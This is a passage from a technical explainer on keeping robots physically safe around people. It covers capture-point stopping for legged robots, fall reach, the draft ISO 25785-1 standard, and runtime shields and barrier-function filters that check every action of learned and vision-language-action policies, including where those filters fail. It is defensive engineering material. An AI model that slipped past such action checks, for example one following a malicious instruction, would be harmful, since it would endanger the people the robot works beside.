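A heavier base makes a robot less likely to fall. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in the wheeled base, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall", but that depends on the load, the floor and how hard the robot brakes.

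### Coming to rest in a given number of steps

A two-legged robot needs power just to stand. It also can't brake too hard, or it will tip over its feet. Bohórquez, Sherikov and colleagues (2016) showed in *Safe navigation strategies for a biped robot walking in a crowd* that one condition can cover both balance and collisions. Every plan must end in a stop that the robot can reach without falling or hitting anyone. If the robot can't find a new plan that meets this condition, it follows the last one that did, much as an arm falls back on its fail-safe trajectory.

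To find out whether a walking robot can stop, engineers calculate its capture point, the spot on the floor where it would have to put its weight to come to rest. If the center of mass is at height *h* and moves forward at speed *v*, the capture point is

*v*√(*h*/*g*)

ahead of it, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot can stop without another step only if its foot already covers that point. The simulated robot in the 2016 study had *h* = 0.8 metres and feet 24 centimetres long. At 0.5 m/s, its capture point is 14 centimetres ahead. If its center of mass is over the middle of the foot, that is 2 centimetres beyond the toe, so it has to take a step.

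Even a legged robot that is standing still may have to step if someone bumps into it. If a 70 kg person walks into an 80 kg robot at 1.6 m/s and the two then move together, they move at about 0.75 m/s. The robot's capture point is then 21 centimetres ahead, well past its toes, so it has to step or fall. A delivery robot on wheels would only roll or slide a little.

When one step is not enough, the question is how many the robot needs. A state is *N*-step capturable if the robot can come to rest from it within *N* steps. Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, use this condition to plan steps for Digit, Agility's humanoid. They model the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg. If the capture point is a distance *d* ahead of the foot when the foot lands, the distance grows during the step by a factor

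*G* = e^(*T*√(*g*/*h*)),

where *T* is the duration of the step. The next foot can land at most *l* ahead of the last one. For the robot to stop in *N* steps, the distance left over must be small enough to stop in *N* − 1. The largest allowed distance is therefore

*d*ₙ = (*l* + *d*ₙ₋₁)/*G*, with *d*₀ = 0.

Suppose a robot with *h* = 0.8 metres can take a half-metre step every 0.4 seconds. *G* is then about 4.06. For a robot that walks steadily, the formula gives a top speed for each number of stopping steps:

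| Steps needed to stop | Largest distance from foot to capture point | Top steady walking speed | Floor space needed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 cm | 0.94 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 15.4 cm | 1.17 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 3 | 16.1 cm | 1.23 m/s | 1.5 m |

At 1.25 m/s, the robot is already taking its longest steps at its fastest rate. It can't take a longer step to reach its capture point, so it can't stop.

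The last column replaces the braking distance. At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs three steps to stop, which take 1.2 seconds and up to 1.5 metres. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 3.42 metres. The body then takes about half a second more to settle over the foot that landed last, which adds 0.8 metres to the gap. A wheeled robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² from the same speed needs a gap of only 1.76 metres.

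Delays also matter more for a walking robot than for a car, because a robot that steps late may be unable to stop, whereas a car that brakes late just needs more road. If a robot at the one-step limit of 12.3 centimetres lands its next foot 0.1 seconds late, the capture point is by then 71 centimetres ahead of the old foot, but the new foot can reach only 50 centimetres. No number of further steps can recover the remaining 21 centimetres, so the robot falls.

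Kyriakopoulos and colleagues count how many full-length steps fit between the robot's foot and the edge of a safe area, and use that number to limit *d*, so the robot slows down as it runs out of room. Their proof has the same form as the RSS induction: a valid plan at one step guarantees another at the next. In simulation, when Digit encountered a closed door that the plan had assumed was open, it slowed down and walked in place. However, the guarantee applies only to the simplified model and to obstacles the robot knows about, not to moving people.

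Bohórquez and colleagues tested a robot walking at 0.5 m/s through simulated crowds of people who ignored it. When the people moved at ordinary walking speeds of 1 to 1.5 m/s, the chance of a collision was always above 50 percent. The robot could predict these collisions and begin an emergency stop, but it could not get out of the way fast enough. The version of the controller that could give up balance to avoid a collision had the fewest collisions, but only because it fell over instead.

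### The space a fall can cover

Whether such a trade helps anyone depends on how much floor the robot can hit when it falls. Suppose a robot 1.7 metres tall is standing still with a 5-degree lean when its power fails. If it topples as a rigid rod, like the falling person earlier, it hits the floor after about 1.24 seconds and can hit anything within 1.7 metres of its feet. The allowances for intrusion and measurement error below come from the robot arm example.

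| Part of the separation distance | Robot stays upright | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the robot covers | 0 m | 1.70 m |
| Distance a person covers at 1.6 m/s before the robot is at rest | 0 m | 1.98 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 0.30 m | 3.98 m |

If the robot could also fall at the end of its three stopping steps, the total distance would exceed 7 metres, and few factory aisles would have that much room.

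These figures depend heavily on posture. A real robot's reach shortens if its knees buckle and lengthens if its arms are raised. Agility's new Digit 5 can reach up to 2.2 metres (7.2 feet), according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If the robot in the example first crouched to 0.9 metres, the total would drop from 3.98 to about 2.6 metres.

A designer can't rely on the contact limits instead. A robot of this height that weighs 80 kg, with its mass spread evenly, releases about 670 joules as it falls, more than 400 times the limit for the chest. A person would not absorb all of that energy, but even 1% of it would exceed the limit.

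### The planned standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers this hazard for industrial robots. According to a proposal for a new standard on the website of the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry.

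The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, so consultation on the draft has begun. TecnoAndroid reported in September 2026 that the committee was still reviewing it and that ISO's member countries would vote on it afterwards. ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028, according to Mint.

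The working group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the methods, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that takes part in the group. One manufacturer could then use a controlled sit and another a reserve battery. But customers could compare the two only if the standard also specified a test, such as cutting the power in the middle of a step.

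The scope excludes workplaces that are open to the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a hospital corridor or a shop. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. A second part, on how to install these robots in a particular workplace, will follow.

### What humanoid makers do now

An earlier version of Agility's Digit robot has a Category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). This works when a person wants the robot to stop, but not when the battery dies. The stop also has to end in a posture that is stable without power, because a robot left standing will fall when the power goes off.

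Neura Robotics, a German company, has prepared its 80 kg humanoid for some faults. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance, the company's founder, David Reger, told Mint. If it can't, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". That would keep the fall close to the robot's feet, but anyone touching the robot is still in danger.

For now, the main protection is to keep people away from the robots. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes about waist-high barriers between people and robots. A barrier that is strong enough and far enough from the robot works whichever part of the robot fails. By the estimate above, a 1.7-metre robot standing less than 1.7 metres from a waist-high barrier could fall across it.

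Agility unveiled Digit 5 on September 15, 2026, as a humanoid that can work close to people, and customers are due to get early access in the first half of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot moves aside or stands still to let someone pass at a distance, and it can sit down if the person comes very close. To compare these responses with a safety rule, a customer would need to know how far away a person is when Digit begins to sit, how long sitting down takes, and which faults would prevent it.

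### Comparing the responses

A robot may need its safe response because one of its components has just failed, so a designer has to consider which components each response depends on.

| Response | What must keep working | If the cameras fail | If the main battery fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut power | Brakes that close without power | Works for wheeled robots and fixed arms | Same, but a walking robot falls |
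| Sit or kneel | Leg motors, balance sensors and controller, for a second or two | Works, but could trap someone underneath | Needs reserve power, or legs that fold slowly without it |
| Set the load down | Arm, gripper and a clear surface | Works only if the robot already knows where a clear surface is | Needs reserve power |
| Retreat | Wheels or legs, and a view of the path | Unsafe | Needs reserve power |
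| Hold still under power | Motors, and balance for a walking robot, for as long as it waits | Works | Needs reserve power, and only for as long as that lasts |

Retreating needs the most equipment, and the robot still has to stop somewhere afterward. Holding still under power gives a robot time to find a surface for its load, but only while its power lasts. For a walking robot, sitting is the best final state in the table because the robot needs power only for the short time it takes to sit down.

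The robot may need an ordered list of responses. A humanoid carrying a heavy box might set the box down and then sit. If its battery is failing, it may only have time to sit with the box in its lap. If a knee has failed, it may only be able to collapse in place. To apply the inductive safety proof from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the designer would have to show before each movement that at least one response will still work after any fault the rule covers, and that the robot has enough clear space to carry it out.

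A separate safety computer solves only part of this problem. NVIDIA's safety processor has its own power supply, so it can still order the robot to sit when the main computer fails, but the legs need power too. Sitting also relies on many parts. If a robot has 12 leg motors and each works 99.9 percent of the time, all 12 work only 98.8 percent of the time, assuming they fail independently.

David Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, argues in B&I's *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that humanoids may have to meet performance level e, the strictest level in ISO 13849-1, which would require redundant parts. His company makes robot arms that compete with humanoids for factory work, but the permitted failure rates support his concern. Level d, which the safety controller in the earlier Digit meets, allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours, and level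 e allows a tenth of that. If 1,000 humanoids worked 20 hours a day and the systems that keep them upright only just met level d, about seven would fall each year, compared with fewer than one at level e.

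## Enforcing the rules on a learned policy

RSS, passive safety and the distance rule for arms limit only how the robot moves, so software can enforce them by checking each action the policy outputs before the motors carry it out. This works even though nobody can list in advance every action a large trained network might output.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) treats an RSS rule as a condition, such as a long enough gap, paired with a response, such as braking. The proof only has to show that the response never leads to a collision if it starts while the condition holds. It doesn't involve the policy. If the software lets the policy act only when the condition will still hold at the next check, a safe response is always available, even if the policy is badly trained or following a malicious instruction.

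The resulting guarantee is that the robot will not break the written rule, whatever action the policy outputs, as long as people stay within the assumed limits, the sensors stay within their stated error, and the fallback works when the robot needs it. The guarantee does not cover how well the robot does its job, so a delivery robot that stands still in the hospital lobby all day satisfies it.

The policy must also be unable to bypass the check. For example, a check on only the arm's motion would not stop a policy from opening the gripper and dropping a wrench.

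### Two controllers and a switch

Engineers have used the simplex architecture since at least the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but may be impossible to verify, with a simple baseline controller that only keeps the machine safe. A decision module switches between them and uses the advanced controller as often as it can.

RSS fits this arrangement closely. The advanced controller can be any driving software, the baseline controller carries out the proper response, and the decision module compares the gap with the safe distance. The decision module switches to the baseline controller just before the gap falls below the safe distance, and switches back once the gap exceeds that distance by a larger margin.

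Even with two margins, the policy and the fallback may alternate quickly. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, with the safe distance of 40.4 metres calculated earlier. The fallback takes over when the gap is only 1 metre longer than the safe distance, and the policy gets control back when it is 5 metres longer. The safe distance shrinks by more than 5 metres for each metre per second that the rear car loses, so braking at 4 m/s² restores the 5-metre margin in less than 0.2 seconds. If the policy then accelerates at 2 m/s², the margin falls back to 1 metre in about 0.4 seconds, so the car would brake and accelerate about twice a second.

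Eberhart and colleagues prove that two remedies prevent endless switching. A counter limits the number of switches, after which the fallback keeps control permanently. A timer makes the fallback keep control for a minimum period each time, and permanently after a set total time. On a road, a car under permanent fallback control might pull over. A delivery robot whose fallback is to stand still would stay where it is until someone restarted it.

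The fallback can have its own fallback. In the researchers' example, a car has to cross to the shoulder and stop at a given place. Goal-aware RSS guarantees that the car will get there only if the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes, ordinary RSS takes over. It no longer guarantees that the car will reach the shoulder, but it still prevents collisions, provided that nobody hits the car from behind. A humanoid's ordered list of responses could use the same layers, with sitting as the fallback for setting down the load and a controlled collapse as the fallback for sitting.

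They tested the arrangement in simulation around a research planner from Mazda, varying the starting positions, the speeds, the stopping place and whether other cars braked. No run ended in a collision, and the car reached the shoulder whenever the other cars held their speed. In one run, the car was accelerating to merge when another car braked for half a second. Ordinary RSS slowed the car and returned control to the planner 3.5 seconds into the run, and the car merged as planned. When the other car braked for two seconds, the original merge was no longer safe, so the goal-aware fallback steered the car into a position farther back and still brought it to the stopping place.

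### Replacing, correcting and masking

Switching to a fallback replaces the policy's action completely. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* also describes methods that change the action to the nearest safe one and methods that prevent the policy from choosing an unsafe action.

| Method | What happens to an unsafe action | What the designer needs | Main weakness |
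|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | The robot carries out a verified fallback instead | A fallback that works from every permitted state | It may brake hard when slowing a little would be enough |
| Correcting | The robot carries out the closest action that passes the check | A model of how each command changes the safety margin | It can push the robot off the path that the policy knows |
| Masking | The policy chooses from a list without it | A short list of possible actions | Most robot arms have a continuous range of actions |

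Correction usually relies on a control barrier function, the kind of safety score that Cosner and colleagues used to study how drivers share responsibility. The function *h*(*x*) is positive when the robot's state *x* is safe with room to spare, zero at the limit, and negative beyond it. If the command *u* makes *h* change at the rate *ḣ*(*x*, *u*), the command must satisfy

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

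Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, often a constant times *h*. When the robot has plenty of room, *h* may fall quickly. As the room runs out, *h* has to fall more slowly, and at *h* = 0 it cannot fall at all. A robot that starts with *h* ≥ 0 therefore keeps *h* ≥ 0.

A safety function is usable only if, in every safe state, the robot can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Distance to a person does not meet this condition on its own, because a fast robot may be a metre away and already unable to stop in time. The function must also account for braking distance.

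If the policy proposes *p* and this command fails the check, the filter looks for the command *u* that minimizes

½‖*u* − *p*‖²

among all commands that satisfy the inequality. For most robots, the inequality is linear in *u*, so a computer can solve the problem within milliseconds.

Masking, which removes unsafe actions from a policy's choices, works best when there are few actions. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff masked every unsafe action for a simulated car that was learning when to change lanes on a highway. According to the 2022 work on arms, the car learned faster than without the mask and had no collisions. An arm with six joints and only ten possible speeds for each has a million combinations of speeds, which are rarely practical to check before every choice. A policy trained with a mask also does not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the mask has to stay in place after training.

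Farrell and colleagues tested warehouse robots that apply a similar idea as they work, checking at most 35 combinations of speed and turning rate. In the pick-and-place trials, robots working among up to two walking people stayed at least 0.71 metres from obstacles. But the network had learned its barrier function from data, with 0.7 metres as the collision threshold, and a motion-capture system supplied all the positions. The trials are evidence that the method works in one test hall, but they don't prove that the learned function satisfies the inequality everywhere.

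### One correction worked by hand

Suppose the delivery robot drives down the corridor at 1.5 m/s and a person may walk toward it at up to *V* = 1.4 m/s. The robot can brake at *b* = 1.5 m/s². Passive safety requires the gap *D* to stay larger than *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*, so a natural barrier function is

*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*) − *Vv*/*b*.

At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 2.15 metres. If the gap is 3 metres, *h* is 0.85 metres.

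The command is the robot's acceleration *u*. In the worst case, the gap shrinks at *v* + *V*, and speeding up also increases the room that the robot needs. Together these give

*ḣ* = −(*v* + *V*)(1 + *u*/*b*).

With *α*(*h*) = *kh*, the inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/(*v* + *V*) − 1).

The policy hasn't noticed the person and proposes to speed up at 0.3 m/s². The filter has only one number to change, so the closest permitted command is either the policy's own or the limit, whichever is lower. With *k* = 2 per second:

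| Gap | *h* | Limit on acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m | 1.85 m | +0.41 m/s² | +0.30 m/s², as proposed |
| 3.50 m | 1.35 m | −0.10 m/s² | −0.10 m/s² |
| 3.00 m | 0.85 m | −0.62 m/s² | −0.62 m/s² |
| 2.15 m | 0 m | −1.50 m/s² | −1.50 m/s² |

While *h* is positive or zero, the limit never requires harder braking than the robot is guaranteed to achieve, so the moving robot can always obey it. Once the robot has stopped, it satisfies passive safety however close the person comes.

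A filter that replaces actions would let the robot speed up until the next check could no longer guarantee a safe stop, then brake at the full 1.5 m/s². With correction instead of replacement, the robot begins to slow gently at about 3.6 metres. With *k* = 1 it would begin at about 5 metres, which is smoother but loses more time in a busy corridor. A very high *k* would delay braking until the last moment, much as replacement does.

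This calculation assumes that the controller acts continuously. A real controller holds each command for a short time, so the designer must add a margin for what can happen before the next command.

### Shields during and after training

The 2022 study tested whether an arm could learn by trial and error while a shield replaced its dangerous motions. In simulation, a six-joint arm had to reach a target beside a person who walked up to a table and used a wrench. The person's motion came from a real recording, and the researchers varied its position by up to 20 centimetres and its start time by up to a second. The policy chose an intermediate target five times a second, while the shield checked the resulting motion 250 times a second and, if necessary, stopped the arm along a verified fail-safe trajectory.

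With random targets, the unshielded arm hit the person while moving in about 20 percent of episodes, while the shielded arm never did. Both arms reached about 65 percent of their targets. In about 10 percent of the shielded arm's episodes, the person walked into the stationary robot, which passive safety allows. The other 25 percent or so of its episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

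The second experiment put the person on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the target reliably. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Each collision ended the unshielded arm's episode, while the shield let the other arm continue and find out what worked. Giving the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions didn't help.

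However, every episode used the same recording of one person. The shield prevented dangerous collisions because the recorded movements satisfied its assumptions about human speed, but the learned detour might not suit someone who moves differently.

Many newer policies learn by copying human demonstrations rather than by trial and error. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a shield to such policies after training. The policy plans 32 actions and carries out the next 8 or 16. As with SARA shield, the robot may carry them out only after the software has checked the space the robot will sweep through and verified a backup stop.

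In a simulated maze, the policy always reached the goal, but only 15 percent of its runs were free of safety violations. It had learned to hit the walls from demonstrations that included collisions. With the shield, 97 percent of runs reached the goal safely. The backup planner alone achieved 58 percent because it couldn't plan far enough ahead. A softer method, which steered the policy toward actions that a second network rated as safe, achieved only 18 percent.

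There were no collisions in any of the simulated tests with the shield, but the shield was given the objects' exact positions. The shield also estimated each joint's highest acceleration from the demonstrations and added a small allowance. If the policy proposed a sharper movement than any in the demonstrations, the arm could leave the space that the shield had checked. The guarantee holds for every proposal only if the designer enforces that acceleration limit separately.

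A real arm with the same shield stacked blocks and moved a bottle among wine glasses, while all the obstacles stayed still. Jung and colleagues report that it did both safely and that the unshielded policy broke the safety rules, but they don't give the number of trials.

### Tests on vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", into robot motion. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Hu and colleagues added a barrier-function filter to such policies to prevent collisions, and Brunke and colleagues used one to enforce constraints that depend on what the objects are. Two tests in 2026 built on Hu and colleagues' filter.

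*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested its filter on a real Franka arm with two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. A camera located the obstacle, and the software enclosed the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, which the filter kept apart. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each task with each policy. With the filter, it had no collisions in 240 runs, which included policies trained on three kinds of data.

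If the runs are independent, 240 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This is a strong result for a sponge and a box, but much weaker evidence of safety for an arm that makes thousands of movements a day beside a person. The filter also guarded only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could have hit something in a more crowded workspace.

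Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and let the obstacle move. The simulated tests covered six patterns of motion, with 624 episodes each. The arm disturbed the obstacle by more than a millimetre in 65.6 percent of episodes without the filter and 27.3 percent with it. The share of episodes with recorded contact fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent.

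When someone carried the obstacle across the path of a real SO-101 arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

These collisions are consistent with the mathematics because the system doesn't meet the guarantee's conditions. It estimates the obstacle's position from images, and the barrier inequality has no term for the obstacle's speed. Most importantly, the filter has no verified fallback, so when no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot carries out the policy's original action, which may be the most dangerous one available. For these reasons, Agarwal describes the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

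In the pattern where the obstacle moved 300 millimetres away, the filtered arm disturbed it in 22.4 percent of episodes when using the cameras, and in 18.4 percent when the software knew the obstacle's exact shape and motion. Better vision alone would therefore not prevent all of these disturbances.

Neither test used a person as the hazard. Agarwal's simulated obstacles moved at up to 0.05 m/s, while ISO assumes that a human arm moves at 2.0 m/s, 40 times as fast. The software updated the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, in which time the obstacle could move 12.5 millimetres and a hand at the ISO speed could move half a metre.

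### Batches of actions and slow answers

Large policies usually produce several actions at once because each calculation takes a long time. In Agarwal's simulated tests, the policy returned ten commands at a time for a robot that used 20 a second, so each batch lasted half a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time. A shield that checked the batch only at the start would have to allow for all that movement. Agarwal's filter instead checks each command just before the robot carries it out.

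The policy can also be much slower than the filter. On a laptop processor, the released version of π0.5 took 343 milliseconds per batch, and a trimmed version took 177. The filter took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99 percent of cases. If the robot waits for each new batch before continuing, it pauses for the whole calculation.

The response time in the safety rule is the delay before the shield can act, regardless of how long the policy takes to compute an action. If the shield can respond within 0.05 seconds, the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s needs a gap of about 2.34 metres under passive safety. The gap would grow to about 3.83 metres if every response had to wait for a 0.42-second planning cycle, like those on Jung and colleagues' real arm. A slow policy is therefore acceptable if a fast shield can stop the robot between the policy's outputs. The shield must use the fallback when an output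 is late, just as it does when one is unsafe.

Some proposed monitors use a large model, for example to work out why a task is going wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that they run about one check per second and that this limits their use against fast collisions. They could detect that a robot is about to put a metal bowl in a microwave, but a separate, faster check would still have to keep the robot clear of people.

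### Lost tasks, drift and deadlock

A shield often lowers the number of tasks that the robot completes, but it can raise the number it completes without a collision.

| Test | Completed without shield | Completed with shield | Completed safely without shield | Completed safely with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, moving a can, diffusion policy | 78% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| Jung and colleagues, moving a can, ACT policy | 74% | 58% | 62% | 58% |
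| Agarwal, simulated moving obstacles | 63% | 61% | 29% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Part of the loss is only apparent, because some policies had succeeded by pushing things aside. In the can test, both policies had learned to shove the clutter away. With shielding, the diffusion policy had to find a path through the gaps and took 1,385 steps instead of 723. Jung and colleagues also compared eight versions of each of four policy setups. The change in safe completions ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16, so a designer can't predict the effect from the unshielded score.

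The ACT policy and the low scores on the real arm suggest another cause. A correction can move the robot to a position that never occurred in training. Suppose a gripper moves straight ahead at 0.30 m/s and a bottle stands 5 centimetres away, 45 degrees to the left. With *k* = 2 per second, the gripper may approach the bottle at no more than 0.10 m/s, but it is approaching at 0.21 m/s. The smallest correction removes the extra 0.11 m/s toward the bottle. The gripper then moves ahead at 0.22 m/s and to the right at 0.08 m/s, about 20 degrees off its original course.

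One such correction does little harm, but after twenty, the gripper may be well to the right of its path in any demonstration, and the policy hasn't learned what to do there. The policy then proposes a poor action, the filter corrects that too, and the robot moves even farther from the demonstrations. Agarwal points out that the policy has no information about the corrections until it receives new images for its next batch. On a benchmark with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

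Huang and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the training data. They gave each policy 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more in which the arm took varied routes. In one set, people guided the arm along curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way. In another, they guided it over or around an obstacle that blocked the direct route. A comparison policy received 150 more ordinary demonstrations instead.

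With the filter on, the comparison policies completed 5 to 40 percent of runs safely. Policies trained on varied routes without obstacles completed 65 to 75 percent safely, and those trained on routes around obstacles completed 75 to 90 percent. Every policy had the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from their variety. The improvement persisted when the obstacle's size, type or position changed.

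They support the method with a short proof. Let *p* describe how often the ordinary demonstrations visit each state, *q* how often the varied ones do, and *s* how often the filtered robot does. If a fraction *β* of the data is varied, its distance from *s* is at most

(1 − *β*) × dist(*p*, *s*) + *β* × dist(*q*, *s*).

This is smaller than dist(*p*, *s*) whenever the varied demonstrations are closer to the states the filtered robot will encounter. But nobody can measure *s* in advance, because it depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. The proof covers only how well the data match those states, so the evidence that the robot completes more tasks comes from the experiments.

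The π0.5 policies trained on varied routes still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, these policies avoided collisions in only 65 to 80 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and 35 to 50 percent of runs with unfamiliar ones.

A designer can also avoid drift by letting the shield change only the robot's speed. The 2022 shield does this by braking the arm along the path that the policy chose, which keeps the arm in familiar states. Huang and colleagues object that an arm limited to its original path can't complete the task when something permanently blocks that path. Waiting therefore works when a person reaches across the table, since they will usually move away again, but not when a box is left in the way. As a compromise, one of the controllers by Parma and colleagues adjusts the arm's speed and also lets the arm leave its planned path within a set limit.

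Even a filter that can steer may leave the robot stuck. If the bottle in the example stands directly in front of the gripper, steering left is no better than steering right, and the smallest correction only reduces the forward speed. The gripper slows as the gap closes, stops short of the bottle, and stays there as long as the policy outputs the same motion.

Some policies can get past repeated rejections by chance. A diffusion policy starts each plan from random noise, so it can produce different plans for the same scene. Jung and colleagues show a run in which the shield rejected one plan after another at a narrow gap until the policy proposed a safe one. A policy that always produces the same plan for the same scene would need help from a planner, or from a person whom the robot calls after a set number of rejections.

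On some tasks, the filter rejects every useful action, so waiting doesn't help. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that spills the contents of an open bag when it tries to lift it without a filter. A filter that steps in only at the last moment prevents the spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag. The paper traces part of the problem to a network that learned to label states only as safe or unsafe. The network gives almost no warning before the limit, so the filter can't tell a slightly risky lift from a much worse one. A score that falls gradually as the bag tips would let the filter make smaller corrections earlier.

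## Judging a claimed guarantee

A safety proof can establish only that one particular harm will not happen as long as certain conditions hold. When a manufacturer calls a robot "provably safe", a safety assessor therefore has to find out which harm the proof excludes, then check each condition: how people move, what the sensors detect, how quickly the robot responds, and how reliably its hardware carries out the rule. Each condition needs its own evidence. The braking rate, for example, has to be confirmed by a brake test even if a theorem prover has confirmed the logic.

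### The harm and the rule

Manufacturers could use the same two words for passive safety, where people can still walk into a stationary robot, or for power and force limiting, where the robot can hit people with limited force.

Once the assessor knows the harm, they get the rule with its numbers filled in and test it on the actual robot. This is easier when the rule is simple. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the robot's speed rises linearly with a person's distance, from zero at the edge of the inner zone to full speed at the edge of the outer one. If the zones end 1 metre and 3 metres from the robot, it should run at half speed when someone stands 2 metres away. The researchers kept the rule linear partly so that a safety assessor could follow it during acceptance testing.

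The checks below use a hypothetical wheeled warehouse robot. A learned policy drives it at up to 1.5 m/s, and a shield enforces passive safety. The robot responds within 0.2 seconds, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s, the passive safety formula requires a gap of 3.19 metres.

### When the sensors are wrong

The proof uses people's true positions, but the robot has only measured ones. If the error in the measured gap never exceeds *e*, a person may be *e* closer than measured, so the robot must keep a measured gap of *d* + *e*. With an error of up to 0.1 metres, the required gap of 3.19 metres becomes 3.29. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest the same approach for their RSS model, although they left sensing errors out of their case studies.

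A reading also becomes less accurate as it ages. In a tenth of a second, the robot and a person walking toward it can get 0.31 metres closer. The manufacturer has to count this delay either as part of the response time or as a position error.

Many detectors cannot guarantee a maximum error and can only give a range with a level of confidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS for this case. If a detector places a pedestrian between 29 and 31 metres away with 95 percent confidence, the car may take only actions that are safe for every position in that range, so the action it takes is safe with at least 95 percent probability.

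That is a weak guarantee for a robot that estimates positions ten times a second, because the person could be outside the range once every two seconds on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising the confidence to 99.99 percent would roughly double the range, to between 28 and 32 metres. Without a confidence level, an assessor can't tell how much protection an error figure gives.

The software adds its margin to a person's measured position, so a wider margin does not help when the detector misses someone completely. A robot set to stay 10 metres from people can still drive into someone it has not detected.

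Storing recent detections helps if the misses are brief. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car, and its tracking software drops the obstacle after nine missed detections in a row. Another five misses lead to a crash. Long runs of misses can be more likely than the miss rate per image suggests, because successive images show the same object in the same light. If a detector missed the obstacle in 10 percent of images, independently each time, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion, but a detector that does not recognize a crouching worker may miss that worker in all 14. The assessor should therefore ask in what share of encounters, rather than images, the robot misses a person, including people who crouch, carry boxes or wear dark clothes.

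*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) estimates the chance of detecting a hazard at each position and has the robot take repeated measurements to reduce misses. If each measurement independently had a 90 percent chance of detecting a hazard, three measurements would miss one hazard in 1,000. The method reserves part of the permitted risk for situations in which the vision model cannot detect the hazard reliably. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how well the designers estimated those chances.

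The robot can instead stop for any object, so that it does not have to recognize people. A laser scanner makes this possible, but the robot then also stops for cartons. The scanner still has blind spots, because a beam at ankle height detects a worker's legs but not an arm that reaches over the robot from behind a shelf.

Losing a sensor altogether is easier to handle, because the robot can detect the loss and stop. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a 2026 test of language models that direct humanoids, the robot stops if its depth camera, which has no safety rating, disconnects. The paper argues that, because of this, none of its safety rules depends on the camera's accuracy. However, one rule limits the robot to 30 percent speed when a person is within a metre, and the monitor gets that distance from the same camera. Unless another sensor checks the distance, the rule does depend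 on the camera's accuracy.

### How delay lengthens the distance

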